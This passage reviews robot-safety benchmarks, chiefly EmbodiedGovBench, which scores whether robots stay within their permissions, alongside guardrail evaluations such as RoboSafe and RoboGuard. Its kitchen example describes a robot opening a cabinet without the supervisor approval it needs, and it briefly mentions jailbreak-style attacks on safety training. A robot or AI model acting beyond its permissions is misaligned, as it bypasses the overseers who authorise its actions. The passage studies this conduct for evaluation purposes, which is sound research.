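*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that meets several of these requirements. It tests whether a robot stays within its permissions when conditions change. In one worked example, a kitchen robot can't find a mug and could search a cabinet, but it needs a supervisor's approval to open it. One robot opens the cabinet without asking and another asks first. Both complete the task, but only the second gets full marks for respecting its permissions.

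| Requirement | What EmbodiedGovBench covers |
|---|---|
| Context labels | It lists the permitted actions and counts rules that silently stop being valid in a new setting |
| Rare contexts | Testers can create unusual conditions, but it groups scores by type of failure |
| Informed attackers | None of its six groups of tests is about attackers |
| Real operators | It measures response times and whether the robot was right to ask, but not whether the person's answer was right |
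| Delay | It measures the time until a person intervenes |
| Tasks lost to caution | Its rules forbid rewarding a robot for refusing everything |

The tests of changed settings are the most relevant to context errors. Rules that worked in simulation may be wrong in a public place, and the benchmark records whether the robot recognises this. The benchmark does not measure operators' accuracy, which is a serious gap because a robot could ask at the right moment, get a quick answer and still act on the wrong context. The supervisor in the kitchen example approves the request after 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time to examine a scene.

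According to Qin and colleagues, most other safety benchmarks for robots and similar agents test whether they avoid dangerous actions. SafeAgentBench covers safe planning, AGENTSAFE covers hazardous instructions and BadRobot covers attempts to bypass a model's safety training. They are proposing an alternative, so they have an interest in emphasising what these benchmarks leave out. But a robot that refuses every dangerous instruction could still mistake a fire for a drill, so a good score on such tests is weak evidence that it will read its context correctly.

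Some individual guardrails have had broader tests. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail that refused 92.3% of unsafe instructions while the robot completed 90.3% of safe tasks. In a separate test with misleading context, it reduced the share of harmful tasks one agent carried out from 86% to 4%. The paper also reports how much time the guardrail takes. RoboGuard's tests included safe tasks and attackers who knew its constraints. Both sets of tests measured whether the robot carried out harmful instructions, so neither gives an error rate for the context label.

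Feng and colleagues call for interactive tests in which the robot's actions change what happens next. They also suggest introducing faults and measuring how often and how quickly the robot's fallback works. These tests would help assess delays and recovery, but the scenarios would still need context labels.

Combining results from separate studies can't replace such a test. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that researchers often develop testing, verification and runtime safeguards separately, with incompatible measures and assumptions. If a designer multiplied a traffic-light detector's miss rate by an operator's miss rate from another study, the result would mix different scenes, robots and definitions of an error. The designer would also be assuming that the detector's and operator's errors are independent.
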